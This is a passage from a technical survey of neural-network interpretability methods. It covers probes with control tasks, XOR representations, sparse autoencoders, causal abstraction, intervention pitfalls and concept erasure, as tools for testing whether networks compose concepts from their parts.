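A probe is itself trained, so it may memorise a task that the network has not solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a second task with random answers. The main task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising which word had which. They define selectivity as accuracy on the main task minus accuracy on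 the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The control distinguishes two probes that otherwise look equally good, by showing how much the larger one can memorise. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the random answers (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

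Selectivity also matters when comparing layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Ranking the layers by accuracy alone might therefore place part of speech a layer too early. The same mistake could happen with parts and wholes, because the identity of a small part is often close to the raw input.

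*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a weakness in control tasks. Hewitt and Liang's measure assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, but a model that represents each word's identity already holds most of what the control task requires. The paper tested a probe that prompts the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

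Control tasks need some adjustment for composites. With only five wholes, random labels are not a useful control, because a probe that can tell the wholes apart can learn any labels for them. Random labels are informative when each class has many members. For instance, if we randomly divided the 210 sets of parts into two groups, a linear probe that read only the ten parts would usually fail to learn the division.

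Some experimenters break the link between input and label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels of whole sequences among the inputs to small models. Control probes trained on the shuffled labels stayed at the baseline for each task, while probes trained on the real labels reached 94% or more. This rules out a lucky fit to noise, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because the shuffling also destroys whatever relation the labels had to the parts.

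Another baseline is to run the same probe on an untrained network. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) includes a concept that is just the value of a single input. A linear probe could read it with at least 98% accuracy from the second-to-last layer of a network with random weights, because enough information about the input reached that layer. If a probe for a composite concept does as well before training as after, its accuracy is not evidence that the network learned the concept.

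### Combinations that a network has no obvious reason to compute

The exclusive or (XOR) of two concepts is true when exactly one of them is true. It is the opposite of the match described above, so no linear rule can compute it from the two concepts. If a probe can read the XOR, we would therefore expect the network to have computed it for some purpose. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) set out to confirm that language models don't represent XORs they have no use for, but found that the models seem to represent them anyway.

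Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, some containing the word "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained linear probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop ending each statement. Probes for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which is true when exactly one of them is present, were perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements, even though the model has no obvious use for this XOR. The same was true for the XOR of every other pair of concepts he tried.

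Marks shuffled the model's weights to test whether the architecture alone could explain the result. Shuffling erased what the model had learned but kept the same weight values. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" because each word still had its own embedding, but the XOR probe no longer beat 75%, the accuracy a probe can get by computing "either or both" instead.

Results from other models are less consistent. One commenter used a different model and Amazon reviews, and reached over 90% accuracy on the separate concepts but at most 75% on their XOR. Others tested the much smaller Pythia-70m and found that accuracy on the XOR rose above 75% only at the last layer, and only at step 16,000 of training. Marks's main dataset was also small. With about 2,400 training statements and 5,120 activations as inputs, the probes could fit almost any labels, so only the held-out accuracy is informative.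 Some held-out accuracies for other concepts were below 50%, which Marks traced to the way he had split the data. He reran the probes on 10,000 other inputs as a check.

Several explanations are on offer, and nobody has settled between them:

- The model may compute many combinations early on, before it can tell which ones it will need.
- It may compute other useful concepts that happen to correlate with the combination, and a probe can add up their faint signals. Marks gave this the most weight, though he was not satisfied with any explanation.
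- It may compute each concept slightly differently when the other is present, for example because the same attention heads carry both.

The last explanation matters most for composites. Suppose the activations are 0 when neither concept is present, u for the first alone, v for the second alone, and u + v + δ for both, where δ is a small interference term. If δ points in a direction outside the span of u and v, a probe can read "both present" from it. Let a and b be 1 when the first and second concepts are present, and 0 otherwise. The probe can then read the XOR as well, because XOR equals a + b − 2ab and ab is "both present". A probe could therefore read a composite from a network that only represents the two parts, with some interference between them.

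Marks also points out that a probe can fail on held-out combinations of concepts even when the model represents the concept being probed. Suppose a probe learns to read concept a from examples in which b is always false. On those examples, a and "a XOR b" are identical, so if the model represents both equally strongly, the probe will rely on both equally. When b is true, "a XOR b" is the opposite of a, so the two signals cancel and accuracy falls to 50%.

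In practice, probes often carry over to new data. Marks and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, whose remark prompted the experiment, both discuss the possibility that models represent basic concepts more strongly than XORs of them. The activations showed signs of this. "Not" and "Alice" lined up with the first and third principal components, which are ranked by how much the activations vary along them, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

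### Strength of representation is a poor guide to importance

Lampinen and colleagues studied this kind of difference in networks where they controlled how each concept was used. They trained a four-layer network with 32 binary inputs to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were statistically independent and had separate outputs, and the network reported both perfectly on held-out data.

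They then measured how much of the variation in the second-to-last layer each concept explained. The easy concept explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%, according to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The easy concept's share kept growing long after the network had mastered that concept, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one. A plot of the two strongest directions showed two clean clusters for the easy concept and hardly any trace of the hard one.

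Part of the gap came from learning order. Teaching the network the hard concept first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest came from the number of ways to compute a hard concept, because each way spreads its signal over different intermediate patterns. The gap vanished when the researchers both taught the hard concept first and counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs.

Other incidental properties had similar effects. Concepts present in 10% of the training data explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that reported eight concepts one after another, the earlier concepts were generally represented more strongly near the output. But the direction of the bias depended on the architecture. Image networks without skip connections were biased towards colour, the easiest concept to learn, while ResNets, in which each block adds its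 output to its input, were biased towards shape, the slowest. When the images showed three objects, both kinds of network represented the properties of one object more strongly than whether the other two matched, although the difference mostly faded by the second-to-last layer.

A composite is usually harder to compute than its parts and appears less often in the training data, and a network usually learns it later. All three tend to weaken its representation. So even in a flat network, we should expect composites to be represented more weakly than their parts, and a researcher who looks only at the strongest patterns may conclude that the composites are missing.

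The later paper shows how the bias distorts comparisons between networks. A network trained on both an easy and a hard concept looked very similar to one trained only on the easy concept, and very different from one trained only on the hard one. In some comparisons, networks trained only on hard concepts resembled each other less than they resembled networks that computed easier ones. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the visible patterns reveal almost nothing about the calculation.

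### Sparse autoencoders and composed features

All the probes so far needed someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead tries to discover the concepts. It is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write it as two steps, where a is the original activation vector and σ is usually a ReLU:

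- f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)
- â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each number in f is a latent, which people often interpret as a concept. The matching column of W_dec is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction â. Training reduces the difference between a and â while penalising active latents, typically through the sum of their values, so only a few latents are active on any one input.

The penalty can lead an SAE to learn a composite that the network does not have. Suppose wheels and windows have perpendicular directions u and v, each of length 1, and both are present. Two separate latents with value 1 reconstruct the activations exactly, with a penalty of 2. A single latent in the direction of u + v, scaled to length 1, also reconstructs them exactly, but its value is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. If the pair is common enough, adding a latent for it therefore lowers the SAE's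 training loss. A researcher might mistake this latent for a car concept, when it only reflects that the two parts often occur together.

If the parts never occur separately, no method could recover them from the activations alone, because nothing in the data indicates how to split the sum. A dataset for studying parts and wholes should therefore include parts on their own or in unusual combinations.

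Training an SAE to use few latents at a time can also keep a latent inactive on inputs that contain its concept. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It arises when one concept always implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". The SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short", and then leave the "starts with S" latent inactive whenever that word appears.

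Chanin and colleagues first reproduced this with four artificial concepts in a 50-dimensional space. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the general concept's latent stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present, and the specific concept's latent pointed along the sum of the two concepts' directions.

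In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" but didn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had only a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed its "starts with S" component. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

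### Dictionaries for hierarchies of categories

Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy by implication, where the specific concept (the child) implies the general one (the parent). "Animal" is therefore a parent of "dog", but "wheel" is also a parent of "car" if every car in the data has visible wheels. An SAE learns only from which directions occur together, so it can treat the two cases alike. Its wheel latent might stay inactive on cars while its car latent includes the wheel direction. Someone reading the dictionary would then conclude that the network recognises cars without representing their wheels, even if it had built its concept of a car from them.

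Newer dictionaries are designed to keep parent and child concepts separate. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains nested dictionaries, in which the smaller ones must reconstruct the activations without using the larger ones. This encourages features for general concepts to stay active. In a toy model with a known tree of concepts, this SAE recovered both parents and children, while in a standard SAE the parent feature was inactive when its child features fired.

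*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds a tree of concepts into the autoencoder's architecture. A small top-level dictionary holds general concepts, and separate dictionaries hold more specific ones, each active for only a few inputs. This follows earlier evidence that language models use one direction to represent whether a category applies and a small subspace to represent which member of the category it is.

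Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when merging pays. They consider a family such as apple, banana and pear under "fruit", and the opposite kind of merging, in which the children collapse into one shared direction. If λ is the penalty for each active latent, k the number of children present and α the size of what distinguishes each child from the family, the shared direction alone is cheaper than separate children when

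λ > α²k / (k − 1).

This formula follows from comparing the losses with separate and shared latents. Separate latents for the k children add λk to the loss and leave no error. A single shared latent adds λ, plus an error of α² for each child if the directions that distinguish the children are perpendicular. With two children present, merging therefore gives a lower loss when λ exceeds 2α². This threshold falls as α shrinks, so SAEs are likely to lose weakly represented distinctions first. To test for the predicted structure in real SAEs, Zhang and colleagues compare families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, with random groupings of words.

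All this work concerns categories. Part-whole relations raise a different problem, because the same part can appear in several places. If a network labels items by place with the formula r = Ax + By, Wattenberg and Viégas expect an SAE to list each concept twice, once for each place, with nothing connecting the two entries, which they call echo features. Their argument is theoretical, but it suggests that "wheel on the left" and "wheel on the right" could look like unrelated concepts. They also warn that a dictionary may miss rare combinations that the network uses. For example, it may have entries for "inspiring" and "architecture" but not for "inspiring architecture".

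*Tree SAE* (2026) sets a stricter condition for calling two latents parent and child. The parent must be active where the child is, and both directions must help reconstruct the child's concept. For a part and a whole, this would pick out cases where the network's car direction contains some of its wheel direction. The condition would miss a hierarchical network that computed cars from wheels but stored the result in a perpendicular direction. It would also accept a flat network whose car and wheel directions happened to overlap, perhaps because both respond to dark circles.

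## Editing part-level concepts to see whether the whole depends on them

Probes and dictionaries show which activations occur together, whereas edits can test causal links. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places these two kinds of evidence on a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with correlations on the bottom rung and interventions on the second. The third rung concerns what would have happened on a particular input under an edit that nobody made.

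A successful edit shows that changing certain activations changes the output under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the experimenter has found the only mechanism, or that the result holds for other inputs. For example, editing a network's representation of wheels can establish that its representation of cars depends on it, but separate measurements are needed to find out how strong that dependence is and what else the car representation depends on.

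### Comparing a network with a program

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions under which a small program explains a large network. The experimenter first writes the hypothesis as a program with named variables. An alignment then assigns each variable its own group of units in the network, possibly leaving some units out, and specifies which activations of that group correspond to each value of the variable. The program is a faithful abstraction if every edit to a variable has the same result as the matching edit to the network.

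The worked example is a composite of two relations. The input is a row of four shapes, and the answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match or both differ. The obvious program checks whether each pair matches (the parts), then compares the two results to get the final answer (the whole).

Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. If we copy the program's result for the first pair from the source to the base, neither pair matches and the answer becomes "yes". A network that implements this program should also switch to "yes" when we copy the activations aligned with that result.

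With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable. A network whose weights the researchers had set by hand agreed with the program every time. Trained networks seldom agree perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network and the program agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is ordinary accuracy.

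### Letting an algorithm find the variables

Early studies tried one group of units after another, which fails when a variable is spread across units that also carry something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that reports whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units are:

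- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "yes" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, copying x₁ should change the output to "yes". But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "no". The network keeps the two inputs separate, but in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the first coordinate is x₁, and copying it raises h₁ + h₂ to 1.88, which changes the output to "yes".

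Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. It runs the network on the base and the source, rotates the activations at one layer, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base, reverses the rotation and runs the remaining layers. It then compares the output with the program's answer for the same swap and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the difference. The experimenter chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns the number.

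Geiger and colleagues trained small networks on the four-object task and compared them with three programs that solve the task by computing different intermediate values. The table shows agreement for a network with 16 units per layer and 8 coordinates per variable, where chance is about 50%.

| What the program computes first | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
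| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

These results are the best of three runs, scored on the data used to learn the rotation. For the program that checks both pairs, the alignments with whole units reached at most 73%.

### Swaps that carry the raw input along

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that a network builds the whole from a representation of the part. The flat network with four inputs could have a layer that holds x1 to x4 alongside a and b, as a residual stream could. If the alignment assigns x1, x2 and a to the variable "first pair complete", every swap also copies those raw inputs. With 0111 as the base and 1111 as the source, c now rises from 0 to 1, as the hierarchical program predicts. The flat network agrees with that program on all 256 pairs, compared with 91% when we swapped only a.

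Experimenters therefore need to check what else the swapped coordinates contain. Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the first to test whether the coordinates for "first pair matches" separately encoded the first object. Agreement stayed at 50% to 51%, and they concluded that the network had computed an abstract relation instead of just storing the objects.

The same check gave a different result in a BERT language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The model aligned perfectly with a program that had a variable for whether the first word implies the second. However, a second rotation could pick out the identity of a single word from that variable's coordinates, with 97% to 98% agreement, so the coordinates stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

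Failing to find raw content in a network is weaker evidence than finding it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the equality experiment. They also failed to align the network with the program that starts from the first object's identity, even with maps more flexible than rotations. Further tests suggested that the activations contained the first object's identity but the map lacked the capacity to use it.

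### Measuring the direct and mediated effects

If an input affects the composite both directly and through the parts, we can measure each route by blocking the other. Let x be an input that contains the composite and x₀ a comparison input that doesn't. Let P(x) be the part representations that x produces, and let Y(x, P) be the network's score for the composite when the direct route carries x and the part representations have the values P.

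- Total effect: Y(x, P(x)) − Y(x₀, P(x₀))
- Direct effect: Y(x, P(x₀)) − Y(x₀, P(x₀))
- Mediated effect, which passes through the parts: Y(x₀, P(x)) − Y(x₀, P(x₀))

The necessity test gives the first term of the direct effect, and the sufficiency test gives the first term of the mediated effect. The general method is called causal mediation analysis. According to Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of a transformer.

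Suppose a network's score for the whole is 0.7 times the contribution from the parts plus 0.3 times the direct contribution. Each contribution is 1 when the whole is present and 0 otherwise, and the network detects the whole when the score is above 0.5. A second network has weights of 0.4 for the parts and 0.6 for the direct contribution.

| Weights (parts, direct) | Intact | Parts removed | Direct route removed | What the labels suggest |
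|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.0: whole | 0.3: no whole | 0.7: whole | Purely hierarchical |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 1.0: whole | 0.6: whole | 0.4: no whole | Purely flat |

Both networks are mixed, but accuracy makes the first look purely hierarchical and the second purely flat. Running both tests doesn't help, because both sets of labels give the same wrong answer. Interchange intervention accuracy has the same problem. If we swap only the contribution from the parts, the first network's output matches that of a purely hierarchical program 100% of the time, as would the output of a network with weights of 0.51 and 0.49.

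Experimenters therefore need to report how far the score moves as well as whether the label changes. In the first network, the direct effect is 0.3 and the mediated effect is 0.7, which recovers the weights.

The direct and mediated effects don't always add up to the total effect. When the total effect is 1, both are 0 if the network needs both routes, and both are 1 if either route is enough. Reporting all three numbers makes these cases visible.

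The direct effect's share of the total also depends on the scale we use to measure the output. Suppose the first network turns its score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))). The direct effect is 30% of the total when we measure the score, but only about 11% when we measure the probability, because the formula compresses differences near 0 and 1.

A direct route may run through the coordinates that an alignment search assigns to no variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the activity in these coordinates as making no functional difference. That would be false in a mixed network, and an experimenter can test this by swapping only that activity and measuring the composite's score.

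### Edits that remove too little or too much

All these measurements depend on the edit changing the part and nothing else. Suppose a network represents a wheel along one direction, but a probe finds a direction 20 degrees away. Erasing the probe's direction leaves about 12% of the signal along the true direction, and a later unit with a low threshold could still respond to it. The original probe would no longer detect the wheel, but that doesn't show that the wheel information is gone.

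A better check is to train a new probe after the edit, and preferably a second, non-linear one. Leftover information is a concern for the erasure test that Lovering and Pavlick ran on image models.

An edit can just as easily remove too much when concepts overlap. Suppose the wheel and window directions have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, and the activations are the sum of the two. Erasing the wheel direction also halves the reading along the window direction, from 1.5 to 0.75. If the car score then falls, the weaker window reading may be partly responsible. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such entanglement limits what researchers can learn from editing a single feature.

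It is less serious here if the edit also damages another part than if it damages the raw input. If the car score falls because the edit weakened the windows, the car still depends on one of its parts. But in a flat network, the score could fall because the edit weakened the outline the network uses to detect cars, which would wrongly suggest that the network builds the car from its parts.

Researchers can measure other concepts after the edit to check whether it damaged them. Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size also helps, but it can't rule out damage to a particular concept that lies close to the part.

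### Activations that no input produces

An edit can also put the network in a state where we learn little from its behaviour about normal operation. In the hierarchical four-input network, a and b are always 0 or 1 without edits. If we set a to 2 while b is 0, then c = ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1, and the output indicates that the whole is present although the second pair is incomplete.

Interchange interventions reduce this risk because they copy activations from real runs. In Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction, the alignment between network and program is undefined for intermediate activations that no input produces, so an edit that creates them has no counterpart in the program.

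However, the combination of copied and original values may still never occur naturally. Experimenters can't avoid this entirely, because the test depends on a mismatch between the parts and the raw input, but they can keep the part representations and the raw information each within their normal range. The average embeddings in the masked-board sufficiency test may not meet this standard, since an average of nine embeddings need not resemble any of them.

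### Later layers that repair the damage

Suppose a network has a backup detector that computes cars from the pixels but stays silent if the parts have already indicated a car. If p is the signal from the parts and r the signal from the pixels, the car score is

p + (1 − p)r.

On an ordinary photograph of a car, p and r are both 1, so the parts supply the whole score. If we remove the parts, the backup supplies it instead and the score stays at 1. The network then looks flat on the necessity test, even though it was using the parts before the edit. Researchers call this self-repair and have seen it in language models, where later attention heads can partly compensate when an earlier one is switched off.

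The remedy is to hold the backup at 0, its value in the unedited run, while removing the parts. The score then falls to 0. Path patching, a more general version of this method, changes what one component passes to another while controlling the other routes.

Editing the parts while the backup is free to respond shows whether the network can compute the composite without them, and repeating the edit with the backup held fixed shows whether the network normally relies on them.

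### Swaps that work through dormant pathways

A learned direction can affect the output even though the network doesn't normally use it. Suppose a flat network has three units:

- h₁ detects wheels, but nothing reads it.
- h₂ is 0 on every photograph, although the output would respond to it.
- h₃ detects cars directly from the pixels.

The car score is h₃ + 2h₂. On a photograph of a car, the activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (1, 0, 1) and the score is 1. On a photograph with neither wheels nor a car, they are (0, 0, 0). Copying either h₁ or h₂ from the second photograph to the first doesn't change the score.

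But suppose an alignment search selects the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. Copying the component along that direction changes the activations on the car photograph to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the score falls to 1 − 1 = 0, so the car concept seems to depend on the wheel representation. The edit uses the wheel information in h₁ to push h₂ to a value it never has on real photographs, which activates a normally dormant pathway.

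Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such swaps can misrepresent the network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, arguing in part that explanations found by distributed alignment search still let people predict and control the network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) think the dispute is resolved once it is clear what each side wants from an explanation.

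The reply is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a network, but it doesn't help decide between the hierarchical and flat hypotheses, which are about how the network computes a composite concept when nobody edits it. In the example, the experimenter could control the car score through the learned direction and still be wrong about how the network recognises cars.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that alignment searches do find misleading directions. It describes linear maps that connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one task, this made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

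### When almost any program fits

Rotations are a restricted kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the restriction. Sutter and colleagues prove that without it, almost any program that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with almost any network that solves it. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Each layer keeps all the information about the input.
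- Each layer has some activations that would produce any given output.
- The network has room for the program's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under the first two conditions, a flexible enough map can calculate any variable in any program from a layer's activations, because the layer still contains everything about the input. The third condition lets the map turn an edited variable back into activations that lead to the answer the program requires. A flat network could therefore align perfectly with a hierarchical program, because the map itself would combine the parts.

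The experiments show that such maps can also be learned. On the equality task, rotations worked much worse in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but non-linear maps worked nearly perfectly in every layer. Non-linear maps even reached over 80% agreement on networks with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The program's only intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned this variable perfectly with untrained models of every size tested. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map gave near-perfect agreement throughout training, although the model began to solve the task only around step 3,000.

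Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low.

### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues show that the problem doesn't depend on complicated maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, and then searched for explanations in two ways:

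- Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits, or subnetworks, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's units as logic gates.
- Starting from two candidate programs, they found 159 perfect alignments between the programs and the network, including some for each program.

XOR can be built from different parts. For instance, it can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". A network might therefore align with two hierarchical programs that use different parts.

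Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, up to about four gates.

These were toy networks, and the counts don't show how many of the explanations differ on whether the network is hierarchical or flat. Two circuits might differ only in which of two similar units detects a part. But the results show that one perfect alignment doesn't rule out the alternatives.

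### Restrictions that make an alignment informative

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the language models that Sutter and colleagues tested, agreement under linear maps followed the model's progress on the task much more closely than agreement under nonlinear maps did. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can magnify a signal.

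Linear maps can find structure that training didn't put there. When Geiger and colleagues ran alignment search on untrained networks, it failed on small ones but had some success when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Experimenters should therefore run the same search on an untrained network of the same size.

A linear map can also miss a variable that the network represents non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. *Parasite Features* found that rotations were too limited for some tasks, while more flexible linear maps were more likely to find spurious pathways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be, and suggest deciding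 case by case.

Testing on new inputs helps because a map that has memorised its training examples will fail. For composites, the test should include combinations of parts that were left out of the search.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a program and a network under intervention does not necessarily show where in the network each variable is. A test that distinguishes hierarchical from flat networks must exclude from a part's coordinates the raw input that a direct route could use. Otherwise the flat four-input network passes the test, even with a map that only selects whole units.

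Experimenters should also run the same search for flat and mixed programs, with the same number of coordinates and the same kind of map. If a flat program fits as well as the hierarchical one, the experiment hasn't distinguished them.

None of these restrictions guarantees a unique answer, and the 2026 papers don't offer a general one. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations fit the evidence equally well. For the network with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, an experimenter who had only the labels but knew that the score was the sum of the two contributions could say that the parts supplied more than half of it. To claim that they supplied all of it, the experimenter would have to measure the score itself.

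## Image models tested on classes built from known attributes

The masked-board networks were tiny and took only abstract tokens as input. Lovering and Pavlick asked a similar question about full-sized image networks, three of which were pretrained on large collections of photographs. They drew their own images and invented the classes so that they would know exactly what each composite consisted of.

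### Eighteen classes and five encoders

Each image shows a group of rectangles, ovals or polygons, arranged horizontally, vertically or in a ring, with clean or fuzzy outlines. Each of the 18 combinations of shape, layout and outline is a class with a made-up name and 1,000 training images. A "dax", for example, has clean ovals in a horizontal layout. A "blick" differs from a dax only in shape, and a "slup" differs from a dax only in layout. The attributes stand in for part-level concepts, and the classes stand in for composites.

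The classes are hard for people. When 150 volunteers saw three examples of each class and then labelled new images, their majority answer was right 63% of the time (guessing would give 5.6%). They often confused clean edges with fuzzy ones.

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector. Three of the five encoders were pretrained, and the researchers used them unchanged. One was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The other two were a ResNet and a vision transformer from CLIP, a system trained on images with captions. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them like tokens of text. The remaining two encoders, a ResNet and a small convolutional network, started from random weights and learned the 18 classes directly.

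Lovering and Pavlick trained linear classifiers on the encoder's final vector, some to name the class and others to detect the attributes.

### Four tests taken from Fodor

Fodor sets five conditions for a theory of concepts. One is that people learn many of their concepts, which Lovering and Pavlick leave out because few would dispute it for neural networks. They turn the other four into these tests:

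| Fodor's condition | What the test requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts apply to things in the world, and people share them | Labels follow the visible attributes | Passed, with about 98% of labels correct |
| Concepts are constituents of thoughts and of one another | An attribute detector works in combinations it was not trained on | Mostly passed, with about 75% accuracy in the harder version |
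| The same condition | Erasing one attribute leaves the others readable | Largely passed |
| Concepts act as mental causes and effects | Erasing an attribute stops the system from telling apart classes that differ in it | Failed by all five encoders |

For the first test, the researchers drew the same arrangement of positions and sizes in all 18 versions, so that two images could differ in only one attribute. They also trained classifiers on images where colour predicted the class. Even when 99% of the images in each class shared a colour, classifiers using the pretrained encoders reached about 75% accuracy on images where colour no longer helped. This test measures only behaviour, so a flat network could pass it too.

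In the harder version of the second test, a layout detector might be trained only on clean ovals and then tested on fuzzy rectangles. Chance is 33% for layout and shape and 50% for stroke, so 75% accuracy suggests that the encoders represent an attribute similarly across classes. Accuracy was higher when the detectors were trained on 15 of the 18 classes.

The last test bears most directly on the two hypotheses. If the network builds classes from their attributes, then after the researchers erase layout, the classifier should still tell a dax from a blick, but not from a slup. But its accuracy on the erased attribute stayed far above chance with every encoder, for both familiar and unfamiliar classes. The same kind of erasure had brought the attribute detectors close to chance, so the classifier must have used information that the detectors did not.

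### How a label can outlive its attribute

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the encoder may represent the composite as its own symbol, alongside the symbols for its attributes, and that the classifier uses only the composite's symbol. This would closely match their results, as a small example shows.

Take only two layouts, horizontal and vertical, and two shapes, oval and rectangle. The final vector has six numbers. The first is 1 for horizontal and −1 for vertical, and the second is 1 for oval and −1 for rectangle. The other four are class units, each of which is 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest. In the order horizontal oval, horizontal rectangle, vertical oval, vertical rectangle, a horizontal oval gives

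(1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

To find the layout direction, we subtract the average vector for vertical images from the average for horizontal ones, which gives (2, 0, ½, ½, −½, −½). Erasing that direction turns the horizontal oval into

(0, 1, ¾, −¼, ¼, ¼).

The layout number is gone, but the shape number remains intact. No linear rule can now separate horizontal from vertical images, because the two groups have the same average. For all four classes, though, the class unit with the largest value is still the correct one, so a classifier that uses the class units still names every class correctly.

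The example leaves open whether an earlier layer computed the class units' values from the attributes or directly from the pixels. The test gives the same result in both cases because the edit comes after those values are computed. It could detect composition only in the last linear step, if the classifier named the class by adding up the evidence for each attribute.

This also explains why the result differs from the one on masked boards. In the board test, Ferry and colleagues edited the parts one stage before the composite appeared, so the network still had to compute the composite from the edited activations. In the image test, the class label and the edit share the same output vector, so an encoder could build its classes hierarchically and still fail.

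A separate symbol is a more plausible explanation for some encoders than for others. Two were trained on the 18 classes, which could have led them to develop class units. The three pretrained encoders had never been shown a dax, and they failed too. They might still represent some combinations of attributes, since networks sometimes compute combinations with no obvious use, as Marks found in language models. But incomplete erasure would explain the failure of all five.

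Lovering and Pavlick report results after one round of erasure, which removes the most prominent direction for an attribute. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced the method in *Null It Out* (2020) and warned that one round is often not enough. They found that gender information in word vectors was spread over dozens to hundreds of directions. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%.

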